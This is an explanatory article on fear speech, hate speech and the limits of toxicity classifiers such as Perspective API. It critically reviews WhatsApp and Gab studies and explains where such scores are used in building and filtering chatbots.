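# Fear speech, toxicity classifiers and safety filters on chatbot output

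## What fear speech is and what a toxicity score measures

Fear speech is language that presents a group of people as a threat to the audience's own group. The term comes from human rights scholarship, where Antoine Buyse's *Words of Violence* (2014) proposed it as a partial alternative to the older idea of hate speech. Computer scientists adopted it some years later because much fear speech contains no insults, and the software that websites use to find abusive posts mainly detects rudeness. Companies now run similar software on chatbot answers, and a polite but alarming answer might get past it.

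Two remarks about an invented people, the Varrin, show how hate speech differs from fear speech. One person writes, "The Varrin are filthy and stupid and I can't stand the sight of them." This is hate speech, which attacks, demeans or insults people for a group characteristic such as religion or ethnic origin. Another writes, "Wherever the Varrin have reached a third of a town, the other families have lost their homes within ten years, and here they passed a quarter last spring." This is fear speech. It contains no rude words, and if it were true, a newspaper could print it as demography. But a reader who believes it has more reason to act against the Varrin than one who has only learned that somebody finds them disgusting.

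Real messages are harder to sort than this pair. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (Saha, Garimella and colleagues, 2021), a study of Indian WhatsApp groups, quotes a definition of hate speech that covers "subtle forms" and humour as well as open attacks, and a strict reader could apply it to the remark about the town. The paper's example of fear speech is also much less calm than the Varrin example. The message claims that Iran broke away from India in 1378, that three Indian states are about to become Islamic and that everyone who wants to ruin the country is a Muslim, and it ends by begging Hindus to share it. A claim about danger is what makes a message fear speech, whether or not the message is calm or contains abuse.

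### How fear can lead to attack

Buyse asked when a state may restrict speech in order to prevent violence. Human rights treaties allow some restrictions but give judges little guidance on which words raise the risk. He looked for guidance in research on how conflicts between groups escalate, leaving aside quarrels between individuals and wars between states.

Buyse starts from a model by the conflict researchers Dean Pruitt and Sung Hee Kim. In their model, as a conflict grows harsher, people come to see someone on the other side as just a member of a category, feel less empathy, and find revenge easier to justify. The groups unite behind more militant leaders. Then the wider society polarises, so moderates lose influence and few people remain who could mediate. Each of these changes results from escalation and also drives it further. Buyse adds the work of the psychologist Ervin Staub,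 who sees mass violence as the extreme end of a process that begins with discrimination and small acts of harm. Once people have used some violence, they use more of it more readily.

The focus on fear comes from studies of ethnic conflict. Buyse takes from them the finding that violence grows largely out of fear stirred up within one's own group, and less out of hatred for the other. This makes sense because most people think it is wrong to attack their neighbours, and a person can hate a group and still regard killing its members as murder. But most people also believe in self-defence. If they become convinced that the other group is preparing to strike, attacking it looks like protecting their own families, and an early attack looks better than a late one. The threat does not have to be real. Buyse cites Donald Horowitz's research on ethnic riots, in which rumours of poisoned water and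 of atrocities that never happened spread before the violence began, and the rioters imagined themselves as defenders.

Buyse applies the same reasoning to texts, using three terms from research on social movements: diagnosis (naming a problem and blaming somebody for it), prognosis (proposing what to do) and motivation (explaining why people must act now). The remark about the Varrin has a diagnosis (they cost other families their homes) and a hint of urgency (they passed a quarter last spring), but leaves the remedy to the reader. He expects the risk to rise when a text blames a group for a grave wrong, dismisses peaceful remedies and calls for urgent action.

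Buyse's central claim gets stronger as the article goes on. Midway through, he writes that fear speech "may be more relevant" than hate speech for judging whether a conflict will escalate. Near the end, he calls it "a much stronger indicator of impending violence", above all when the audience hears that the other group means to exterminate them. His argument between the two statements is theoretical. He does not compare speeches that preceded violence with speeches that did not, or count how often fear and hate turned up in each. His ranking of fear above hate is a plausible reading of the literature on ethnic conflict, but it still needs such a test.

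Buyse writes that there is "rarely a direct causal link" between expression and violence. The effect of words depends on whether violence has happened recently, who is speaking and whether the audience hears anyone else. During Kenya's post-election violence of 2008, radio broadcasts urged the "people of the milk" to take out the weeds in their midst. Listeners knew that the milk people were the Kalenjin and the weeds were the Kikuyu, but an outsider would have taken the words literally. Buyse prefers to strengthen competing voices early and keep criminal law in reserve.

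### Rival definitions and a message that divides them

Buyse defines fear speech as "expressions aimed at instilling (existential) fear of another group". Computer scientists usually quote a narrower version. Saha and colleagues add "ethnic or religious" before "group" and attribute the whole definition to Buyse. The addition suited their study of messages about Muslims, but it excludes fear of groups such as journalists or the supporters of a political party, which Buyse's wording includes.

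The related idea of dangerous speech is slightly older. Susan Benesch coined the term and founded the Dangerous Speech Project, which now defines it as any expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against members of another group. This sets a lower threshold than an earlier wording of hers, which Saha and colleagues quote and which required a "significant probability" of catalysing or amplifying violence. Both wordings define dangerous speech by its likely effect, whereas Buyse defines fear speech by its aim.

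The two ideas overlap in what the Dangerous Speech Project calls "accusation in a mirror": telling people that a minority is about to attack them, when that minority is the one in danger. Cathy Buerger, a researcher at the project, gives an example in its *Dangerous Speech and Gun Violence*. A convincing speaker tells an audience that members of another community are on their way to attack. Nothing in the message is openly hateful, but violence begins to feel like self-defence. The project also holds that nobody can recognise dangerous speech from its content alone, without knowing the speaker, the audience, the medium and the historical setting. Some dangerous speech never mentions the target group and only calls moderate members of the audience's own group traitors.

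Two later definitions cover more targets. Greipl, Hohner and colleagues (2024), in *“You are doomed!” Crisis-specific and Dynamic Use of Fear Speech*, studied German-language far-right, conspiracy and COVID-19 protest channels on the messaging service Telegram. They define fear speech as any deliberate communication that portrays an entity, such as a group or institution, as harmful on a cultural, societal or existential level. A sober article about inflation also describes a threat, so to separate fear speech from ordinary worry, their coders looked for what they call affective flags, meaning words such as "disaster" or "collapse", or wording that divides people into us and them. Posts that laid out a concern rationally, with few or no such flags, went into a separate category, and posts in which open hostility had overtaken the fear went into another.

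Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026), in *From Emotion to Expression*, reviewed these definitions and merged them into one with three parts: the speaker deliberately uses strategic language, the text portrays an entity as an inherent or imminent threat, and the speaker's primary aim is to evoke fear or concern in order to influence attitudes, justify actions or shape policy. They stress that fear speech in this sense need not be hostile to any protected group, and mention that anti-smoking campaigns rely on fear without being hate speech. This makes the wider definition harder to use for a filter, because fear speech can now include texts that do people good. The third part is also hard to check. Greipl and colleagues concede that a fearful post may be sincere paranoia or disguised bigotry, and that an outsider often cannot tell which.

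One post in the Telegram study shows how much the definitions differ. Its writer warns that a cartoon from Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, encourages children who feel they are transgender to take deadly puberty blockers.

| Definition | What makes a text count | The Planned Parenthood post |
|---|---|---|
| Fear speech, Buyse | Aim of instilling fear of another group | Doubtful: he has groups in conflict in mind, and this is an organisation |
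| Fear speech, Saha and colleagues | The same, for an ethnic or religious group | No |
| Fear speech, Greipl and colleagues | Deliberate portrayal of any entity as harmful | Yes, as a direct form |
| Fear speech, Shankaran and colleagues | Strategic language, a threatening entity, a primary aim of evoking fear | Yes, if the writer mainly wanted to alarm |
| Dangerous speech, Dangerous Speech Project | Can raise the risk that the audience condones or joins violence | The text alone cannot settle it |

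The disagreement affects the numbers researchers report. Greipl and colleagues classed between 21 and 34 per cent of the posts by radical and extremist actors as fear speech. Their total includes warnings about governments and elites, which Saha's annotators would not have counted because they were looking for fear of Muslims. The studies that compare fear speech with toxicity scores, on WhatsApp and on the platform Gab, use the narrower sense.

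### What a toxicity classifier predicts

A toxicity classifier is a model that gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. Perspective also returns separate scores for insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and a few other attributes.

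Perspective learns to score toxicity from human ratings. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), which used Perspective on tweets, explains that between three and ten crowdworkers read each comment, and the share who call it toxic becomes its label. If six out of ten do, the label is 0.6. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, trained a version on 38 million labelled records, heavily skewed towards English. The score predicts what share of similar raters would call a text toxic. The raters were not asked whether a comment was true, or what a reader who believed it might do.

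By that standard, the insult about the Varrin should score high and the remark about the town should score low, and a classifier that scored them this way would be working as intended. A few raters might call the remark "unreasonable", which would raise its label somewhat, and others might think it would drive Varrin readers out of the discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the instructions let raters treat either rudeness or the expectation that people would leave as sufficient, although the public definition requires both. Still, raters are judging conduct in a conversation, and fear speech can be polite. It may not make people leave, either. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which hostility towards an out-group was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter.

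Perspective also has two technical limits. It scores a text without considering the speaker, the target or the surrounding conversation, all of which the Dangerous Speech Project considers indispensable. Hartmann and colleagues also report that it scored only the first 501 characters of each input, roughly 85 words of English. If a long message opened with history and reached its threat in the fourth paragraph, the score would have covered only the history.

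Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, describes a score such as 0.48 as the probability that a reader would perceive the attribute in the comment. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial dataset, half toxic and half not, that doesn't resemble any real stream of comments. As a result, the scores don't correspond to how severe a comment is or how far annotators agree about it. It is therefore safer to use the scores to rank texts than to read them as the percentage of readers who would find a comment toxic.

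A filter flags or blocks a text when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Older documentation for the Coral Project's commenting system, *talk plugin toxic comments*, gives a default of 0.8, above which the software rejects a comment. Researchers have often used 0.7, so a comment that scores 0.75 is toxic in many papers but publishable on a site with the Coral default. Saha and colleagues found a mean score of 0.48 for fear speech and 0.57 for hate speech, but a filter compares each message's score with the threshold, so the means alone don't show what share of each set it would block. Depending on how the scores are spread, the two shares might be nearly the same or very different.

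### Reading the accuracy figures

Suppose that a site receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are fear speech, and that its filter flags 50 messages, of which 30 are fear speech. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly of the sought kind: 30 out of 50, or 0.6. Recall is the share of that kind that the filter finds: 30 out of 100, or 0.3. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean,

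$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which comes to 0.4 here. Now let the site lower its threshold, so that the filter flags 200 messages and 60 of them are fear speech. Precision falls to 0.3, recall rises to 0.6, and F1 is again 0.4. The stricter site stops twice as much fear speech and blocks 140 innocent messages where it used to block 20. A single F1 figure hides that choice completely.

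Some studies report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, here fear speech and everything else. A filter that never flags anything would score 0 on fear speech and about 0.95 on everything else, for a macro F1 of about 0.47. A macro F1 near 0.5 can therefore come from a very poor detector.

Precision also depends on how rare fear speech is in the messages being filtered. The original filter wrongly flagged 20 of 900 ordinary messages, a little over 2 per cent. If it were given 100,000 messages containing the same 100 pieces of fear speech, at the same error rates it would find 30 of them and wrongly flag about 2,220 ordinary messages. Its precision would drop from 0.6 to just over 0.01. Precision measured on a test set in which a third of the texts are fear speech is therefore a poor guide to precision on a service where hardly any are.

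AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen negative example gets a lower score than a randomly chosen positive one. Suppose three fear messages (the positives) score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and two ordinary messages (the negatives) score 0.1 and 0.3. The fear message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rank fear speech as less toxic than ordinary messages.

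At a threshold of 0.7, the filter in this example would catch nothing despite its AUC of 0.83, because no message scores that high. An AUC from one task also may not hold for another. A classifier that separates rude comments from polite ones almost perfectly may do no better than chance at separating fear speech from ordinary posts, because the posts it has to detect are different.

### Where a score can enter a chatbot's life

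A company can use a toxicity score at four points in making and running a chatbot, and failing to detect fear speech has a different consequence at each.

Engineers may score the text collected for training and discard whatever the classifier flags. Google and DeepMind have reported doing this with Perspective, according to Hartmann and colleagues. If the classifier gives fear speech low scores, it stays in the training data, and the model can learn its arguments and style. The model may just as well learn to recognise them, so we can infer little from this failure alone about how the finished chatbot behaves.

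Developers can also use toxicity scores in training, as labels for wording the model should avoid. DExperts, a method for controlling what a language model generates, used labels based on Perspective's scores. A developer who relies on such labels steers the model away from rudeness, but neither toward nor away from politely worded alarm. Other parts of the model's training may or may not address that kind of speech.

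Researchers also use toxicity classifiers to test models. They have a model write a large number of texts, score them and publish the result. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts with Perspective scores attached, and HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, both use Perspective to score toxicity. A classifier's blind spot at this stage affects the published results but not the answers users receive, though it can mislead readers who take "low toxicity" to mean "safe".

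The last point is the output filter, a separate check on an answer before or while the user sees it. This is the only point where the score can stop a finished answer from reaching the user. Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* describes a version for businesses that, by default, scores the language model's output and returns a flag with the score. The customer's developers decide what to do with the result.

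A failure at one point does not necessarily cause a failure at another. A chatbot may have trained on a lot of fear speech and still decline to write any, because later training taught it to decline. In that case, its output filter could be useless against fear speech without any user being harmed. Another model might pass every toxicity test and still produce an alarming falsehood about a minority, which an output filter might then block because its written policy forbids such claims.

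However, when one classifier does several of these jobs, it can make the same mistakes in each. Hartmann and colleagues describe how developers used Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the resulting models. Its errors in filtering recurred in grading, so the test scores looked fine. Perspective's low scores for fear speech on WhatsApp are evidence about that classifier. Their implications for a particular chatbot depend on whether and where its developers used a similar one.

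## The WhatsApp study: fear speech in Indian political groups

The researchers who ran fear speech through Perspective were originally looking for hate speech. Kiran Garimella and his colleagues began collecting messages from political WhatsApp groups in India in 2018, during a spate of lynchings there. In Scroll.in's *The complex truth of misinformation and hatred on WhatsApp in India*, Garimella recalls that the team found few explicit attacks on Muslims, although most people assumed such groups were full of hatred of them. The team instead found stories that portrayed Muslims as a danger. He said a message would warn that Muslims would be the dominant group by 2050, rather than call them traitors.

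In the slides for their paper, Saha and colleagues give three possible reasons why they found so little hate speech in the WhatsApp groups: India punishes it, political groups have a public image to protect, and the team could see only some of the public groups. They suspect that people wrote fear speech partly to get around the law and protect that image. The shortage also left the team with no WhatsApp hate speech to compare with the fear speech, so they used hate speech from Twitter, which weakens the paper's best-known result.

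### Collecting and labelling the messages

The team bought two dozen phones and searched Google, Facebook and Twitter for links that let anyone join WhatsApp groups mentioning a politician or a party. They monitored a little over 5,000 groups from August 2018 to August 2019, a year that included a general election and a major terrorist attack on Indian soldiers. Many of the groups supported the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had organised on WhatsApp before its rivals, but hundreds belonged to Congress and other parties. Saha and colleagues call this a convenience sample and do not claim it represents WhatsApp in India.

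The researchers collected 2.7 million text messages. They kept only those in Hindi and English and removed most of the spam, which left 1.4 million messages from about 110,000 users. To find messages about Muslims, they started with a few obvious keywords and used a language model to find others that appear in similar contexts. They kept the relevant ones and repeated the process until nothing new came up. Every message they later labeled contained at least one of these keywords, which probably affected the toxicity scores.

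Two doctoral students trained seven undergraduates to recognise fear speech against Muslims. The guidelines gave examples about the past (a Mughal ruler demolishing a temple), the present (a growing Muslim population), religion (misread verses of the Quran) and the future (Muslims taking over top government posts). A message counted as fear speech even if only part of it induced fear. Three annotators read each of 4,782 distinct messages and classed 1,142 as fear speech by majority vote. The largest themes were riots in Kerala and Muslims' supposed exploitation of Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system.

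The annotators' agreement was 0.36 on a measure called Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

About 24 per cent of the messages were labelled fear speech. If each annotator used the label at that rate, two of them would agree by chance about 64 per cent of the time, and a kappa of 0.36 means that they actually agreed about 77 per cent of the time. Most of that is agreement that a message is not fear speech. By the same arithmetic, when one annotator called a message fear speech, a second did so only about half the time. Saha and colleagues point out that related hate-speech projects have had lower agreement, and a majority of three is more reliable than one person. Still, many of the 1,142 messages labelled fear speech must be borderline.

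WhatsApp users often pass on a message with small changes, so the team used a hashing technique, which gives similar texts similar fingerprints, to find near-duplicates of the labelled messages. They checked 100 of these matches by hand and found errors in 1 per cent. The matches extended the data to 7,845 fear-speech posts and 19,107 others. The larger dataset is useful for studying how messages spread, but the sample for testing whether a classifier can recognise fear speech is still 1,142 texts.

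### Is fear speech less toxic than hate speech?

Perspective gave the fear speech a mean score of 0.48 and the hate speech 0.57, a statistically significant difference. Saha and colleagues infer that existing algorithms are poorly suited to detecting fear speech. But the hate speech sample had only 155 posts. Saha's team took them from a Twitter dataset that other researchers had built to study hatred of immigrants and women, keeping the hateful posts that contained one of the team's English keywords for Muslims.

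| | Fear speech | Ordinary messages | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Indian WhatsApp groups | The same groups | A Twitter dataset |
| Distinct texts | 1,142 | 3,640 | 155 |
| Length | About 500 words on average | About 464 words on average | A tweet, at most 280 characters |
| Language | Hindi and English | Hindi and English | Selected with English keywords |
| Mean Perspective score | 0.48 | Close to fear speech | 0.57 |

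Platform, length, language and labelling rules all change along with the kind of speech, and any of them could produce a gap of 0.09. Length is an obvious possible cause, because an insult can take up half a tweet but may be only one line in a 500-word message of stories and appeals to share. A better test would compare fear speech, hate speech and ordinary posts from one site, as some of the same researchers later did with Gab.

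Perspective's 501-character limit would also have covered only about a sixth of the average WhatsApp fear-speech message. Talas and Hutchings discovered the limit while scoring song lyrics from a cybercrime forum for *Hacker's Paradise*.

The limit may not have existed when Saha's team scored the messages. Talas and Hutchings ran their test in 2023, two years after the WhatsApp paper came out. In between, Lees and colleagues described a new Perspective model, which Jigsaw pretrained on sequences of at most 512 bytes. The limit is close to that length, which suggests that it came with the new model. If so, the WhatsApp scores may have covered whole messages.

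The paper doesn't explain how the team scored Hindi. In early 2021, Perspective supported English and five other European languages, according to AI Business' *Jigsaw says its AI-based comment moderation service now processes 500m requests*. Jigsaw later added Hindi and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common online. The team used English translations for a separate analysis of vocabulary, so it may have used them here too. The description of the team's published code lists no notebooks about Perspective, so it doesn't show whether the team did this.

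The scores are nearly worthless if the Hindi messages were not translated. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective gave a score of 0.10 to a four-word sentence containing a Hindi obscenity in Latin letters, and 0.97 to the same sentence with the English equivalent. If the team translated the messages, the scores depend partly on whether the translation software kept or softened the abuse.

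### Why the ordinary messages matter more

The fear-speech messages' mean score of 0.48 is fairly high compared with scores for text used to train language models. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, scored a large collection of web pages, books and other training text. Almost three quarters of their samples scored below 0.2, and only about 4 per cent scored above 0.5. The comparison is rough because their text was very different from political WhatsApp messages and they probably used a later version of Perspective.

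Some of the 0.48 may be a reaction to the mention of Muslims rather than to fear. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a sentence asking God to have mercy on suffering people, which scored 0.36. Replacing "people" with "muslims" raised the score to 0.67, because Perspective treated the group's name as a sign of toxicity. Every WhatsApp message in the labelled set contained a keyword of that sort.

The same reaction would raise the scores of ordinary messages about Muslims, such as festival greetings, Quran quotations, news and political argument. Saha and colleagues plot the average score for these messages but don't give the number. They write that the fear-speech average is closer to this average than to the hate-speech average. They give this comparison only one sentence, but it deserves more because a fear-speech filter has to separate fear speech from messages that people should be free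 to send.

Ordinary messages and fear speech both averaged near 0.48, so a threshold low enough to catch most fear speech would also block a large share of ordinary talk about Muslims. If ordinary messages had averaged 0.20, with the scores of each kind bunched near their mean, a threshold of 0.35 would have caught most of the fear speech and blocked few ordinary messages. Hate speech's higher scores make no difference to this problem. The average hateful tweet scored 0.57, so even it would have passed a filter set at 0.7.

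The comparison with ordinary messages is also much fairer. Both sets came from the same groups in the same year, contained the same keywords and were nearly the same length, and the same annotators labelled them. If the team translated the Hindi, it presumably translated both sets. But if Perspective scored only the openings, the two kinds may have received similar scores because the frightening parts came later. The paper also reports only averages, without an AUC or the share of each kind above any threshold.

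### Hate-speech tools and a purpose-built detector

The team also tried two tools made for hate speech on the labelled messages. The first was a lexicon of Hindi and English hate terms. The team counted any message containing one of these terms as fear speech, which gave a macro F1 of 0.53. The second was a pretrained multilingual hate-speech model, which reached 0.49.

These scores are close to chance, since 24 per cent of the distinct messages were fear speech and marking 24 per cent of them at random would give a macro F1 of about 0.50. This comparison is better evidence of a blind spot than the gap between 0.48 and 0.57, because it doesn't depend on the tweets. However, it covers only those two tools, and neither is Perspective.

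The vocabulary analysis found significantly more language about crime, aggression, weapons and suffering in fear speech than in the ordinary messages, so a classifier trained to detect fear speech had differences in wording to learn from. The team trained several classifiers and got the best results from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on 100 languages. It could take only 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each message, and did best with 128 from the start and 128 from the end.

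This detector had an AUC of 0.83, so it would usually rank a fear-speech message above an ordinary one. But its precision was 0.51, so about half the messages it flagged were false alarms. The paper's other figures imply that it found roughly 70 per cent of the fear speech. Its accuracy was 0.76, the same as a program would get by labelling every distinct message ordinary.

A second human confirmed a first human's fear-speech label only about half the time, so some of the model's apparent false alarms must be messages on which reasonable readers differ. The model had an easier target than the second human, though, because the team compared its labels with a majority vote. Other errors were plainly the model's. The team examined 200 of its mistakes with LIME, a tool that estimates which words drove a prediction. In some cases the model had relied on common function words, and in others it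 had detected that the message was about Muslims but missed the fear. One message it missed began with an apparently sarcastic call to "increase brotherhood" and then claimed that Muslims had mercilessly attacked a funeral procession for uttering the name of the god Ram.

Saha and colleagues ran the detector on every message that contained a keyword. It flagged about 18,000 messages, 12,000 of them distinct, but they decided it was too imprecise to analyse the results further. In their slides, they say no existing model was precise enough to deploy at scale. Even a precise model would have needed a policy to enforce. Garimella told Scroll.in that Facebook had no rule against fear narratives except in Myanmar, and that this might be for the best because a broader rule could overreach.

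### How the messages spread

Each distinct fear-speech message appeared on average about 6.9 times in the collection, compared with 5.2 for other messages. More people sent it, to more groups, and more days passed between its first and last appearance. All these differences were statistically significant. According to the abstract, fear speech also tends to "spread faster", but the team counted copies, senders, groups and days, none of which measures speed.

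The paper gives two explanations. The first is that the messages' "strong narratives and arguments" overcome people's inhibitions about sharing. The second is that the people who send them are well placed to spread anything. Some evidence supports the second. Fewer than 3,000 users posted any of the identified fear speech, and a tenth of them posted about 90 per cent of it. In a network linking users who belonged to the same group, those who had posted fear speech were nearer the densely connected core than other users with similar posting habits, although the effect was small.

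A link in this network shows only that two people were in a group together, not that either passed a message to the other. Someone who joins dozens of political groups will move towards the core of the network and also have dozens of places to paste a message. The matching accounted for how often people posted, but not for how many groups they had joined. Comparing fear speech with ordinary messages from the same senders would help separate the effect of the text from the effect of the sender's reach, but the paper doesn't do this. The paper also counts only the copies that reached the monitored groups, because encryption hides what people forwarded in private.

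### The survey and the question of violence

To learn what the users believed, the team uploaded their phone numbers to Facebook and advertised a short survey to those with a matching account, around half of them. The numbers belonged to three sets of users: about 3,000 who had posted fear speech, about 9,500 who had posted none but belonged to groups with a lot of it, and about 10,000 from groups without any. In just under a week, 119 people answered, 85 per cent of them men.

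Each respondent saw two claims taken from fear speech and two from other messages, and said whether they believed them and would share them. One of the fear-speech claims was that Afghanistan separated from India in 1761 to become an Islamic nation. People in the two sets connected to fear speech were more inclined to believe and share the fear-speech claims than the others, and people from the remaining groups showed the reverse. None of these results was statistically significant. Saha and colleagues note this when they report the results, but their summary and conclusion state the pattern without the caveat.

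The paper also reports the political views of the three sets of respondents. Among those who had posted fear speech, 43.6 per cent supported the BJP, compared with 15.8 per cent of those from groups without it. The percentages fit sets of 78, 22 and 19 respondents, which add up to exactly 119. If these sizes are right, the 15.8 per cent is three people, and those who had posted fear speech answered at more than ten times the rate of the comparison set. The respondents may therefore be unusual in other ways.

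The paper also describes the claims that did not come from fear speech as true facts, but the example in the team's slides is the statement that a Muslim is not a terrorist and a terrorist is not a Muslim. Someone who rejects that is expressing an opinion about Muslims, and probably held it before joining any WhatsApp group. A larger survey with the same questions could show that people in fear-speech groups think worse of Muslims, but researchers would have to ask the same people before and after they read the messages to find out whether the messages changed their minds.

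The study's design can show even less about violence. The paper opens with religious killings in several countries and the Delhi riots of 2020, but the team stopped collecting messages in August 2019 and did not match any of them to an attack. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can pinpoint fear speech as the cause of violence, but they also assert that fear speech lowers the threshold for violence, which their data could not test. In the interview, Garimella cited the Delhi riots as an example of where such messages can lead, but later said that India "might not have had large-scale offline consequences" so far.

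The study also cannot test Buyse's view that fear speech is a better warning of violence than hate speech, because the groups contained so little open hatred.

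## The Gab study: fear, hate and ordinary posts on one platform

Two years after the WhatsApp paper, some of the same researchers compared fear speech, hate speech and ordinary posts on Gab, a social network that resembles Twitter but removes very little of what its users write. *On the rise of fear speech in online social media* (Saha, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) started from an archive of 21 million posts, written by about 280,000 users between October 2016 and July 2018.

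All three kinds of post came from the same site and period, and the same pool of people labelled them, so the comparison avoids most of the problems with the 155 hateful tweets in the WhatsApp study. Length could still account for some of the difference in scores, because a Gab post can run to 3,000 characters and the paper doesn't report how long each kind of post was.

### Choosing and labelling the posts

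Four undergraduates and 103 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled about 10,000 posts as fear speech, hate speech, both or neither. The definition of fear speech was wider than in the WhatsApp study, covering fear of any group defined by race, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, disability or gender. The guidelines listed ways a post might describe that group as dominating others, such as taking their jobs, occupying their land or killing them. Around 1,800 posts counted as fear speech and 4,000 as hate speech.

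Agreement between annotators was 0.34 on Fleiss' kappa, slightly below the 0.36 for WhatsApp. In a trial on the first 1,000 posts, the four undergraduates had reached 0.51 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.30 for the full set. Labels this noisy tend to bring the average toxicity of the fear and ordinary sets closer together, because some posts in each set belong in the other. The true difference in toxicity may be somewhat larger than the measured one.

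Many posts were also labelled as both fear speech and hate speech. *Fear and Loathing on the Frontline* (Gerard, Theisen and colleagues, 2024), which reused the labelled posts, reports that 44.8 per cent of 9,441 posts were ordinary, 19.7 per cent were fear speech and 42.4 per cent were hate speech. These shares add up to 106.9 per cent, so about 650 posts, more than a third of the fear speech, must have had both labels. One of them claims that illegal immigrants have killed thousands of Americans and tells the immigrants to "stop breeding out of control".

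### The scores from two classifiers

| Kind of post | Approximate number | Mean Perspective score | Mean Detoxify score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 4,000 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Fear speech | 1,800 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary posts | 4,200 | 0.47 | Not reported |

Perspective scored hate speech 0.18 higher than fear speech, twice the gap in the WhatsApp study. Since the Gab posts all came from one platform, the WhatsApp gap can't have come only from using tweets for the hate speech. But part of the gap on Gab follows from the definitions. The guidelines counted any post with a racial slur or a derogatory word as hate speech, and toxicity classifiers detect such words best. As in the WhatsApp study, the small difference between fear speech and ordinary posts, here 0.04, is more informative.

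Gerard and colleagues' Detoxify scores show that the gap between fear and hate doesn't depend on one version of Perspective. But Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, isn't an independent check. Its makers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) scored millions of American political tweets with both tools and found that the scores were strongly correlated. Because the two classifiers learned from similar ratings, they will probably miss similar things.

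Gerard and colleagues also used a language model to label posts for "othering", or portraying another group as fundamentally different and threatening. Posts that compared people to animals or objects had a mean Detoxify score of 0.81. Othering posts without such comparisons averaged 0.42, although they included claims that a group threatened the writer's culture or physical safety. Detoxify's scores seem to depend much more on how crudely a post describes people than on how dangerous it makes them sound.

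Fear speech in the Gab study scored about as toxic as the ordinary posts in the same sample, with a mean of 0.51, although the paper's abstract states that it has "almost zero toxic content". That phrase may refer to rude words, which some fear speech does not contain. For example, the paper quotes a post that describes migrants marching through Mexico as an invading force and calls for the army to stop them, in language a newspaper could print. But the annotators also labeled as fear speech a headline that calls a Black man a "Tree-Dweller", and one of the paper's examples of popular fear speech uses a racial slur and complains about how Black people smell.

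### Why the ordinary posts score so high

Those ordinary posts were not typical of Gab. Lima, Reis and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing (Un)moderated Textual Data in Social Systems*, ran Perspective on 7.8 million posts from Gab's first year and found that only 19.4 per cent scored above 0.5. If the scores of the ordinary posts in the labelled set formed a bell curve around 0.47, more than 40 per cent would exceed 0.5. Perspective changed between the two studies, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large.

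The most likely reason is how the team chose posts to label. A random sample of Gab would have contained little fear or hate. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) describes a random sample in which about 8 per cent of the training posts counted as hate, under a somewhat different definition. To find more, Saha and colleagues searched for posts containing certain keywords, at first mostly names of communities. After each round of labelling, they dropped the keywords that had brought in too many ordinary posts. The ordinary posts they kept therefore contained words that often occur in hateful or fearful ones.

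The labelling rules probably raised the scores too. A post counted as "normal" if it was neither fear speech nor hate speech, and under the guidelines it could still contain slurs or political propaganda. Attacks on the media or government institutions also counted as normal, however abusive.

On Gab, as on WhatsApp, some of the effect may come from the names of groups. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found the word "gay" in 0.7 per cent of all samples of text written by a language model, but in 4.1 per cent of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. As a rough check, one author read 50 samples and judged 32 per cent to be false positives and another 34 per cent unclear. An earlier comparison by Borkan and colleagues found that a newer version of Perspective reduced this bias around identity words but did not remove it.

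If group names inflated the scores of all three kinds of post equally, the gaps between the scores would stay the same.

### What a threshold would block

Saha and colleagues conclude that separating fear speech from normal posts with such a classifier would be "very difficult if not impossible", but they give only the mean scores. They compared fear speech with hate speech using the Mann–Whitney test, which counts how often a post from one set scores higher than a post from the other. Dividing that count by the number of possible pairs would have given the AUC. The paper reports only that the difference was statistically significant, and with thousands of posts even a small difference would be.

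A worked example can show roughly what the means imply. **The following figures are assumed, apart from the three means.** Suppose that each kind of post has bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 0.2. A filter would then flag these shares:

| Threshold | Hate speech flagged | Fear speech flagged | Ordinary posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 17% | 12.5% |
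| 0.6 | 67% | 33% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 52% | 44% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 71% | 64% |

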